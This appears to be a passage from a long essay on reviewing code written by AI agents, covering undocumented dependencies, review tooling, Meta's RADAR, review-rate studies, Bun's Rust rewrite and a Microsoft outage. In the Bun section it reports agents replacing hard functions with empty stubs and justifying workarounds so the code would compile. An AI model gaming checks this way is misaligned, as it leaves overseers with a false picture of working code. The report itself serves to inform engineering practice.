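Using a different model for review therefore seems sensible if it is easy to arrange, but it is unclear how much this helps. A better test would start with changes that one model had written and reviewed, then compare a second review of each change by the same model with one by a different model.

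An easier precaution is to have the same model review the change in a new session. Before opening a pull request, the Claude Code team has a separate agent read the diff without the earlier conversation. The new session starts without the author's explanation of why the code is right, but the model still has the same general habits.

Any two reviewers that have only the repository will both miss the nightly job, whichever company made the models, so giving one reviewer more information would help more than adding another. deptry will report the undeclared dateutil import even if every language model misses it, because it checks imports against declared dependencies the same way every time.

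### Asking for unrecorded dependencies

A team can tell Code Review what to look for in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Anthropic says that rules there work more reliably than the same rules in a long `CLAUDE.md`, whose violations Code Review treats as minor by default. For the shop, the file might contain:

```
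## Unrecorded dependencies
Report these as Important, even if the code works today.
Cite a file and line for every claim about the code.
```

- New outside package: find its line in pyproject.toml. An entry in
  the lock file isn't enough.
- New import from another module: check that the name is public.
- New fixed value, such as a rate or a status: search for other copies.
  Look for the same countries or names, not just the same numbers.
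- New query: find what has to write the rows first, and what starts it.
  If that isn't in this repository, post a question. Don't guess.
  Keep the question even if you can't verify the answer from the code.
```

Requiring a file and line follows Anthropic's advice and stops the reviewer from inferring what code does from its name. The agents that check findings also receive `REVIEW.md`, so its last line instructs them to keep a question they would otherwise discard.

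A reviewer with these instructions might post the following comments on the revenue report. They are invented to show what useful answers would look like.

```
Important  reports/revenue.py:3
  Imports dateutil, but pyproject.toml doesn't list python-dateutil.

Important  reports/revenue.py:4
  Imports _net_amount from billing. The leading underscore marks it
  as private. Is there a public function that subtracts refunds?

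Important  reports/tax_rates.py:1
  checkout/tax_rates.py:1 has a table for the same countries. A change
  to one won't update the other.

Important  reports/revenue.py:18
  Selects orders with the status "settled", but no code in this
  repository sets that status. What sets it, and when does it finish?
```

The last comment is the most valuable, although it doesn't identify the nightly job. The author has to ask the operations team about it, and can then write the January test and record the dependency.

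Anthropic suggests excluding anything that automated checks already enforce. If the shop runs deptry and Import Linter, it can delete the rules about packages and imports from `REVIEW.md`. The rules about fixed values and queries should stay, because a rule-based program is much less likely to detect a rewritten tax table or check what sets a status.

Documents can give the reviewer facts that it couldn't get from the code. In an example from Anthropic's course page *AI in the PR review loop*, a new panel requested data every time it appeared on screen. The team's written plan required the panel to keep a copy of the data because the system behind it allowed only 50 requests a second. The reviewer reported the problem only because it had read the plan. The shop could similarly point its reviewer to the decision record on tax rates and to the full issue, which says that accounts will open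 the report at nine.

Developers often run a review on their own machine before they submit a change. Anthropic's command for these local reviews, `/code-review`, reads `CLAUDE.md` but not `REVIEW.md`, so rules that should also apply to them have to go in `CLAUDE.md`.

The shop should also test the instructions. Because the reviewer's answers may vary, the shop could run it five times on the original revenue report and count how often it reports each of the four dependencies. It should also run the reviewer on a few changes without such problems and count the needless questions it produces. If the reviewer finds the copied tax table in only two of the five runs, the instructions need rewording, and someone should keep searching for copies by hand in the meantime.

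## What people should review, and how

Someone at the shop has to find time to look for what the checkers and AI reviewers miss. If agents submit 120 pull requests a week and a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing them all would take 60 hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites his earlier research, in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on reviews. At that rate, each developer would review for 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, and the shop would need about 21 developers to share the work.

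*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company that met this problem after setting a target for using AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. Some of that rise may have had causes other than AI. When the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, they cautiously estimated that output had risen to 1.46 times its earlier level.

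The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

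The revert rate stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. In the view of He and colleagues, these results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the results are weak evidence about undocumented dependencies. Two weeks is too short for most of these dependencies to fail, and when one does, the team may fix it without reverting the change that introduced it.

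### How Meta chooses changes

A team that doesn't have time to review every change can try to identify those that least need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that does this. Meta built it after the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

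When an agent at Meta submits a change, such as one that removes unused code, RADAR first checks whether the change is eligible. The agent works from runbooks, each a prepared prompt for one kind of task. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and produced enough merged changes to judge. Some code always goes to a person, including open-source code and code covered by financial reporting rules. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes.

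A machine-learning model then scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Changes from a runbook with an established record pass if they are among the safest 50%, while those from most other AI sources must be among the safest 20%. For code that people write, the default is the safest 5%. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a limit that flags 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would get through, which is why RADAR has further stages.

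Next, a language model checks whether each part of the change is of a kind that Meta considers safe, such as removing dead code or adding logging. It also looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors or large structural changes. It accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR also runs deterministic validation, meaning fixed checks that don't depend on a model's output, though the paper gives little detail about them. If the change passes every stage, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. RADAR sends changes that fail at any stage to a human reviewer.

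The route for code written by people is slightly different. The author of an approved change can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, about 62%. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. But RADAR selects changes that seem safe, so the ones it merges should cause fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. A fairer test would be to send a random half of the changes RADAR would merge to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

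Meta also relaxed its risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues say safety remained stable. But they give only overall incident and revert ratios, with no figures from before and after the limit was relaxed. Their results show that Meta can run this process on a very large scale, but not how much risk it adds or removes.

### The "330% reduction"

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they must have calculated something else. They give neither the formula nor the times, but two calculations could produce the number. Suppose the median is 10 hours with RADAR:

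| What 330% might mean | Median with human review | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Human review takes 3.3 times as long | 33 hours | 70% |
| Human review takes 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long | 43 hours | 77% |

Houck assumes the first meaning. The second is at least as plausible, because someone could get the reported figure by dividing the time saved by the time taken with RADAR instead of by the original time. Either way, the reduction is probably between 70% and 80%. Adams and colleagues also report that changes spend 35% less time waiting for and undergoing review. That figure could be correct, but if they divided by the time taken with RADAR there too, the real reduction is about 26%.

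### Why a risk score can miss a new dependency

A model that predicts incidents has to learn from past ones, and an undocumented dependency can easily lead people to blame the wrong change. Suppose the shop merges the revenue report in June and an engineer removes pandas in November. The shop goes down, and the incident record lists the November change as the cause. A model trained on that record would learn that removing packages is risky and that the revenue report was a safe change. Sixty days without an incident is also weak evidence of safety when a dependency takes five months to fail.

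RADAR's AI review could miss the November change too. Its list of safe changes includes removing dead code and tidying imports, and removing a package that no code seems to use looks like both.

The shop should therefore have a person review some changes whatever their score, including any that add an import from another module, copy a fixed value, query data that something else must prepare, or edit the manifest, a public interface or the architecture rules. A program can detect most of these changes. If 70 of the week's 120 pull requests contain none of them and pass the other checks, people can review the other 50 and a random 7 of the 70. That takes 28.5 hours instead of 60, and the random sample can show whether the selection is missing anything.

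Amazon reportedly uses the engineer's experience instead to decide which AI-assisted changes need senior review. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every such change, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which draws on a Financial Times report from March 2026. Amazon introduced this rule after a series of outages. In an internal briefing, it linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes and listed, as one of several causes, new uses of generative AI that still lacked established practices and safeguards. The article doesn't give the number of outages that AI-written code caused.

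A senior engineer is more likely to know about the nightly job than a risk score is to account for it. But the rule treats a corrected spelling mistake the same as a new payment system. If the shop had three senior engineers, and junior and mid-level engineers submitted 90 of its 120 pull requests, each senior engineer would spend 15 hours a week on approvals. They would probably start to approve changes without reading them properly.

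### How to read a change

To find undocumented dependencies, it seems better to start with the description and the issue and work out what the change needs than to read the diff from the top looking for mistakes. Nobody appears to have tested this way of reading in an experiment, but it suits the kinds of dependency that the other checks miss.

If the revenue report's description says only that it adds a page with 14 passing tests, the reviewer can ask for a better one before reading further. Otherwise, they go through the diff and list everything the change newly relies on:

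| In the diff | What has to stay true | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| The import of dateutil | The package stays installed | `pyproject.toml` |
| The import of `_net_amount` | The helper subtracts refunds and nothing else | Billing's code and its developers |
| The status "settled" | Something sets it before anyone opens the page | The order code, then the operations team |
| The table of tax rates | The rates stay current | A search for other copies |
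| The entry that registers the page | The page loads without an error | The start-up code |

The reviewer doesn't have to decide yet whether any of these is a problem. Writing the list first makes it harder to skip a line just because the code around it looks tidy.

Reviewers then ask who else relies on anything the change alters. Most of the revenue report is new, but the registration entry, which a reviewer could easily skip, adds it to an existing list of pages, so an error in the report could stop the whole shop at start-up. The same question would help later reviewers even more. If the billing developers searched for `_net_amount` before renaming the function, they would find the report's import.

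Next, the reviewer should open files outside the diff. The billing code shows exactly what `_net_amount` subtracts, and checkout's tax table leads to the decision record that forbids copies. A search for the code that sets "settled" returns no results. The reviewer should treat this as a finding, because it means the report relies on something outside the repository.

Reviewers sometimes bring this wider knowledge to a change. Farrag describes an agent's pull request to Phoenix, an open-source project, that edited documentation on evaluating data. A reviewer pointed out that people more often use a different function, `async_evaluate_dataframe`, which was in a file the agent hadn't touched. Comments like this are fairly rare, as Farrag's 6.5% figure suggests. The odds of one were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in a project's number of code files. If 5% of comments in a project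 with 100 code files mentioned code outside the change, this would predict about 6.6% in a project with 1,000. Most of the increase seems to be between small and mid-sized projects.

Finally, the reviewer asks the author about one decision whose reason isn't clear from the code. Asking one such question usually gets a better answer than asking ten. For the revenue report, a good question is "How do you know that all of last month's orders are settled by nine?" An author who has looked into it will mention `settle-orders` and when it finishes. Replying that the query selects settled orders only describes the code. If the reply seems to come from the agent, the reviewer should ask what the author checked, because a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the job has run.

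An audit of one open-source team supports paying attention to side changes in a pull request. In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) used AI agents to turn 4,176 past review comments into 57 checks, then applied them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The agents found around 700 issues, and neither people nor bots had raised 71% of them. Cate's impression from the examples was that reviewers often focused on the main change and missed a problem in a side change.

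Human reviewers raised 43% of the issues that needed judgement, but only 9% of the missing tests and 5% of the issues that an automated check could find. These numbers are rough because agents simulated the checks, which they had based on the same reviewers' comments. They are still a good reason to let deptry look for the missing manifest entry, so that the reviewer has more time for the nightly job.

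The missed issues did little measurable harm. Of the 345 that Cate could trace, 20 had a later fix on the same lines, compared with about 17 expected by chance. But the follow-up would have counted the revenue report as harmless. It lasted only 2 to 42 days and, as Cate points out, couldn't measure problems that appear more slowly, such as architecture that makes the next change harder.

### How reviewers treat agents' changes now

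It's unclear whether people review agents' changes more or less than they used to. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in public GitHub projects, over half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people.

Whether that is really a large improvement depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. For undocumented dependencies, it makes more sense to count the developer as the author, because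 someone who forgot the nightly job when writing the issue will probably forget it again when reading the result.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI and counts only formal reviews by someone other than the author. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active developers may account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from around 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% when the analysis followed the same active projects over time. The people who submit the most AI-written code therefore seem to get the least review, so teams have good reason to check their own review rates by author.

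These studies also count an approval as a review even if the reviewer barely looked at the code. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with review experience. The most common requirements for starting to review an AI-written pull request were passing tests (66.5%) and a clear description or purpose (56.9%). About 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code.

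The respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change that passed its tests without asking for more explanation:

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
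| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop was for restructuring, which seems reasonable because passing tests can't show that the new version relies on the same things as the old one. Some of the drop may come from the survey's design, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat these differences as upper limits.

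The respondents' reasons for putting off a review also match the problems in the revenue report. Nearly 65% would defer a pull request with a vague AI-generated description, and 46% would defer one with unfamiliar code and no context or rationale. Some suggested asking for evidence suited to the change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration. For the revenue report, that evidence might be the nightly job's finish time and a comparison with last month's invoices.

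These answers describe what reviewers say they do. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined the outcomes of 717 agent pull requests to popular GitHub projects. Of the 353 that were rejected, 35.7% had a clear technical failure, 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or going inactive, and 33.1% had no visible reason. A rejection therefore isn't good evidence that the agent's code was wrong.

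A merge is similarly weak evidence of a thorough review. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that anyone had asked for a revision or added a correction. For OpenAI's Codex, this was true of 165 out of 167. Some of these changes may have needed no correction, and a reviewer can read carefully without leaving any record. When people did step in, they dealt more often with missing tests, build settings or the project's conventions than with the main function of the code.

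The reviewers who closed changes without comment missed a chance to prevent repeated mistakes. If the shop rejected the revenue report without comment, the next agent could copy the tax table again. One sentence about decision record 14 would give the author something to add to the context file.

### Should people still read every line?

Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, argues that line-by-line review can't survive. An agent can write 500 lines in five seconds, but a person needs 30 minutes of concentration to review them. As the queue grows, reviewers either approve changes without scrutiny or argue about style, while everyone else waits. This prediction fits the finding by He and colleagues that silent approvals per reviewer doubled.

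Thoughtworks wants to achieve the purposes of code review in other ways. Engineers would write tests before the code and use strict types and architecture rules to limit what an agent can do. A person would step in when a change broke one of these limits. Developers would design difficult parts together and periodically read agent-written code to maintain their understanding of the system, while other checks would look for bugs.

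This plan is coherent, and there is evidence for several of its parts. For example, compliance improves when agents receive a checker's errors. But Thoughtworks offers no measurements of a team that has replaced ordinary review with the whole plan. The plan also relies on people knowing the important limits in advance. The shop can't write a rule about the nightly job, for instance, until somebody realises that reports depend on it.

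One argument for human understanding is that review does more than find bugs. Houck says teams also use it to share knowledge, build a sense of ownership and teach junior engineers. In his research, developers wanted AI to find security problems and flag risky changes, but they didn't want it to merge code or take final responsibility. Adams and colleagues accept that automatic review may reduce the spread of knowledge. They say a network analysis found the trade-off favourable so far, but they don't give its results.

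Understanding how code gets its data also helps people diagnose failures. If the revenue report is missing a day of orders and nobody ever understood how the report gets its data, whoever investigates has to start from nothing while the accounts department waits. An agent could help, but it wouldn't have the job's schedule.

The two sides disagree less about reading than the headline question suggests. A reviewer could read all 240 lines of the revenue report and still miss the nightly job it depends on, because the line that selects "settled" orders is correct. A reviewer who only skimmed the arithmetic could find this problem, the most serious in the change, by asking what sets that status. The evidence supports no longer having people read every pull request in full, but it doesn't support merging a change that adds a dependency when nobody can say what the code depends on.

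### A million lines in eleven days

The rewrite of Bun shows how much code a team can replace without reading every line. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

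The pull request added more than a million lines. At Thoughtworks' rate of 500 lines in half an hour, one person would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to read a million lines. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner relied on three things instead. The first was a test suite with a million assertions. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Zig and Rust versions in the same way. The second was AI review. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another corrected it. The reviewing agents received the diff but not the author's reasoning. In one case, they found code that passed memory to another library and released it before that library had finished with it. The code compiled without errors but could have crashed the program.

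The third was to correct the process instead of individual lines. Sumner spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. During the rewrite, he read the agents' output for recurring problems. When he told the agents to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He changed the instructions so that reviewing agents rejected any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

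According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first full version of the rewrite took about two days to write. Much of the remaining time was spent getting it to compile and pass the tests. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner says that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June and that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any official release. This supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the new version, but it doesn't show how many faults the rewrite introduced. Sumner also has an interest in the project's success.

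Even if the rewrite went as well as Sumner says, the conditions were unusually good. The old program was a nearly complete specification, since the new one had to do the same things. Sumner also kept the old architecture so that the team could still maintain the code, and he postponed most improvements. Developers who understood the Zig version could therefore apply much of what they knew about its design to the Rust version, even without reading the new code line by line.

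The agents rewriting Bun could learn what the program should do by running the old one, but the shop's revenue report is a new feature with no earlier version to compare it with. Its 14 tests are based on the agent's assumptions. A reviewer can learn that the report has to wait for the nightly job only by asking someone who knows about the job, or by waiting until a day is missing from a month's revenue.

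## Keeping the code understandable after the merge

Suppose the shop merged the revenue report in June and nobody asked what sets the status "settled". The next chance to find the dependency comes when something around the report changes. Until then, the team can try to keep any failure small, easy to trace and quick to undo, and to make sure somebody still understands the system well enough to repair it.

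### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of its servers or users and compares their errors with everyone else's. If the errors are similar, the team extends the release step by step. Suppose the shop has ten servers and an engineer removes pandas. If only one server gets the new version at first, it fails to start because the report can't import dateutil, but the other nine keep taking orders.

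Staging June's release of the report wouldn't have revealed this, because pandas was still there. The shop therefore has to stage every release, including those that seem to be only cleanup.

For faults that appear at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure during a stage is:

chance of a failure = 1 − (1 − share of requests that fail)^(number of requests)

If 1 request in 1,000 fails, a release stage that handles 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of showing a failure, and one that handles 3,000 has a 95% chance. These probabilities don't apply to faults that occur only on a particular date or under a particular load. The revenue report can miss a day's orders only on the first of the month, so a staged release on the fifteenth would not reveal the fault, however many people used the page.

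### A fault that waited more than three months

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook and Teams, failed on 12 November 2026 because of a change that had passed a staged release in July. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect on the gateway servers that handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service. The main disruption lasted nearly 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026).

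The July change was made to fix an earlier problem. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, Microsoft rolled it out worldwide over several weeks without seeing any issues, and it then ran for more than three months. Under heavy load, processes on a gateway server competed for the same locked resource, and the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. The load tests had missed this defect because they used older, weaker machines.

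Then, at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem made Teams switch to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service, and later in the day North American traffic reached its peak. Servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to other servers, and those failed too. At worst, over 80% of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

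Microsoft says these conditions together would normally have been harmless. The July change worked only while the load on each server stayed below a level nobody knew about, a condition much like an undocumented dependency.

Microsoft first called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained*, 2026), and later also ruled out AI tooling. The outage is therefore good evidence of how long a fault can exist before it causes a failure, though it isn't evidence about code written by agents.

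### A way back that still works

The age of the change also slowed the repair. Microsoft's rollback tools and feature switches, which turn code off without a new release, couldn't quickly undo a change made in July, according to Infobae's *Un error de julio que nadie detectó causó la caída de Microsoft* (2026). Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the fix, restart it again and return it to service. The change was first reversed on part of the capacity at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

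A smaller team can practise this. The shop could take a change it merged three months ago, undo it on a temporary machine, run the tests and time the whole exercise. If later changes depend on the old one, the attempt will probably fail, and it is much better to learn that during practice than during an emergency. The revenue report should also have a switch that removes its page, so that an engineer can turn off a broken report without affecting the rest of the shop. The program has to check the switch before it imports the report's code, or the switch won't help if dateutil is missing.

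An untested rollback can do harm. In 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new code on seven of eight servers. The new code reused an old switch, and on the eighth server that switch started a trading function that Knight hadn't used since 2003. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers in response, and the old function started there too. Knight lost over $460 million on about 45 minutes of orders.

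### Comparing production with the record

A team can also look for dependencies before they fail by recording what the live program uses. In distributed tracing, each incoming request gets an identifier, and every service that handles it logs the identifier, the caller and the time. A program can use these logs to list which service calls which, then compare the list with the team's documented dependencies. The comparison can reveal undocumented dependencies, as well as documented ones that don't appear in the logs, which may be out of date or just rarely used.

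Tracing calls wouldn't connect the revenue report to the nightly job, because they meet only in the database. The shop therefore has to record which programs write and read each column:

```
column          written by                read by
orders.status   checkout, settle-orders   reports
```

PostgreSQL, for example, can log every query and the name of the program that sent it, if each program gives its name when it connects. Logging every query can slow a busy database, so the shop might do it only for a day or two around the end of the month. An engineer who wants to move `settle-orders` can then see from one line that the reports use its results.

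Tracing tools often keep only a sample of requests to save storage, and a sample can easily miss monthly work. If the shop keeps 1% of requests and the accounts department opens the report five times a month, the chance of recording any of those visits that month is about 5%. It makes sense to keep every trace from rare jobs and pages.

Tavakoli and Alimadadi's results give some support to watching a program run, although they recorded test runs and not live traffic.

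### The missing day in August

If the shop had done none of this, the dependency on the nightly job might come to light when an accountant notices that the total for August has changed. On 20 August, an engineer moves `settle-orders` from two in the morning to noon. At nine on 1 September, the accountant opens the August report and copies the total, about €483,900, into a spreadsheet. When the accountant opens the report again a week later, the total is €500,000.

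The developer who investigates finds nothing wrong at first. The job has already run, so the page now shows the correct total. All 14 tests pass, and nobody has edited the report since June. But the difference of €16,100 is about one day's sales, and the database shows that the orders from 31 August became "settled" at 12:04 on 1 September. The developer searches the repository for the code that sets this status and finds nothing. The developer then asks the operations team, and the engineer remembers moving the job.

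If the payment provider confirmed 4,650 payments in August and the report counted only 4,500 orders, a simple comparison could have triggered a warning on the page at nine o'clock. Nobody would have needed to know about the nightly job to set this up, which is why comparing a result with a second, independent count is useful. It also works for faults that a staged release can't catch.

The quick repair is to move the job back to two in the morning. Afterwards, the team should add a note to the job's own schedule, where the engineer would have seen it:

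```
# settle-orders must finish by 08:30 on the 1st of each month.
# The revenue report counts only settled orders, and accounts
# opens it at 09:00. Ask the owner of reports before changing this.
0 2 * * *  settle-orders
```

Other people will come to the same dependency from other directions, so one note isn't enough:

| What the team adds | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| The note in the schedule | An engineer who wants to move the job |
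| An alert if the job hasn't finished by 08:30 on the first | Whoever is on duty when the job fails |
| The test in which the last day's orders are still unsettled | A developer or agent that edits the report |
| A decision record on why the report waits for the job | Anyone who wants to redesign either one |

Microsoft's plans after its outage follow the same pattern on a larger scale. The company will add the newest high-core servers to its load tests and use more realistic traffic, according to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026). It also plans to confine a Teams switch-over to the affected region and give different services separate gateway capacity. These changes could also prevent failures from other defects, because they address the conditions that made this one so damaging.

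Small incidents deserve this treatment too. IBTimes UK reports that an internal Microsoft memo relayed a remark by Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president, that the failed component had had "roughly ten years" of acceptable failures. That is only one comment, but a team that accepts a failure without writing down its cause will probably see the same failure again.

It's unclear how often changes by agents lead to incidents like the missing day. Companies that sell monitoring and testing tools publish surveys on this, but the surveys are weak evidence because respondents usually estimate from memory and the seller benefits from a high number. A team would learn more from its own records if it noted, for each incident, which change triggered it, which change introduced the dependency, and whether an agent wrote either one.

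### When nobody can explain the system

The developer solved the August problem because the engineer who moved the job was still there to ask. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a program depends on such people far more than its documents suggest. The theory in the title is the knowledge that lets programmers relate the program to the part of the world it deals with, explain why each part of the code is the way it is, and judge how best to change it. Naur thought no documentation could fully express this knowledge.

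His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full code, detailed documentation and advice from the first, but several of the additions it proposed ignored what the compiler's design already made possible. The first group immediately saw simpler solutions. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the first group's guidance, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs.

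Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, applied this idea to agents in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt* (2026). Technical debt refers to shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is a loss of people's understanding of the code, and it can build up even when the code is clean. Storey describes a team of students who, by week seven or eight of a course, couldn't make simple changes without breaking something. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

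Both accounts are persuasive, but they are examples rather than measurements. Student teams got stuck like this long before agents existed. Naur's second group struggled even though it could talk to the original programmers, which most maintainers today cannot do. If Naur was right, the shop's notes and decision records will help less than their writers hope, but if he overstated the case, much of the problem may come from teams not writing the reasons down at all.

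### What the experiments show

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), from Anthropic, reports the best-known experiment on AI help and coding skill. Its participants were 52 developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They all used Trio to build two small features, half of them (chosen at random) with an AI assistant that could write the code and half without. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

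The group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though press accounts often describe it as "17% lower". The averages differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). If the scores followed a bell curve, someone who had worked without AI would score higher than someone who had used it about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

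With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.2 (a small effect) to 1.3 (a very large one).

People who let the assistant write or debug most of the code averaged under 40%, while those who asked it about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% or more. Each of these subgroups had between two and seven members. People also chose their own approach, so the stronger learners may simply have asked better questions.

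The experiment is sound evidence that people can learn less about a library when they first use it if they let AI write the code. It can't show whether a team gradually loses its understanding of its own system, because the developers took the quiz right after the task and would never have to maintain the code. They also used a chat assistant, and someone who hands a whole issue to an agent may learn even less.

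Research outside ordinary software work suggests something similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which they could ask for AI help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone. But they chose when to ask, so this comparison can't prove that the help caused the difference.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. One possible explanation is that the strongest users used AI to supplement their practice, while others used it to replace practice. This suggests that how people on a software team use an agent may matter more than how much they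 use it.

### Asking an agent to explain the code

One could reply to Naur and Storey that people no longer need to understand the code themselves, because an agent can read the whole repository and explain any part of it in a minute. This is a serious argument, because agents are good at following calls through unfamiliar code and can search old commits and issues faster than any colleague. Colleagues also forget things or leave, and their memory of a decision from two years ago may be partly invented.

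The reply is much stronger for what code does than for why. De La Cruz cites Ozkaya's point that architecture decisions record why a system has its structure, not merely which code exists. An agent can get the first from the code but needs the second from somewhere else:

| Question about the shop | Can an agent answer it from the repository? |
|---|---|
| Which orders does the report count? | Yes |
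| How does it subtract refunds? | Yes |
| Why shouldn't a module have its own tax table? | Yes, because of decision record 14 |
| Why does the report leave out orders that are only "paid"? | Only if the issue or a record gives the reason |
| Why did the nightly job run at two in the morning? | No |

An agent could still give a plausible answer to the last two. It might guess that the job runs at night because the database is quiet then. If the engineer believes this but finds that the database is busy at night, moving the job to noon will look like an improvement. A team can test its own agent by asking it ten questions whose answers somebody already knows, half of them about reasons, and counting how often it replies "I don't know".

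Connecting the agent to the issue tracker, the team's chat and the job scheduler would change some of these answers to yes. I expect this would narrow the gap considerably, but the agent still couldn't find a reason that nobody wrote down.

Someone also has to think to ask about a dependency. The engineer who moved `settle-orders` could have asked an agent which reports depended on it, and an agent with access to the database logs might well have answered correctly. But the engineer was thinking about the database's load, not revenue, and didn't ask. People who understand a system know which questions to ask before they change it, and that knowledge is hard to get on demand.

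### Owners, explanations, clean-ups and limits

Every module should have a named owner who can explain it and who approves changes to its public interface. Things outside the repository, such as the nightly job, should have owners too. The owner should be one person rather than a team, because each member of a team can easily assume that someone else understands the module.

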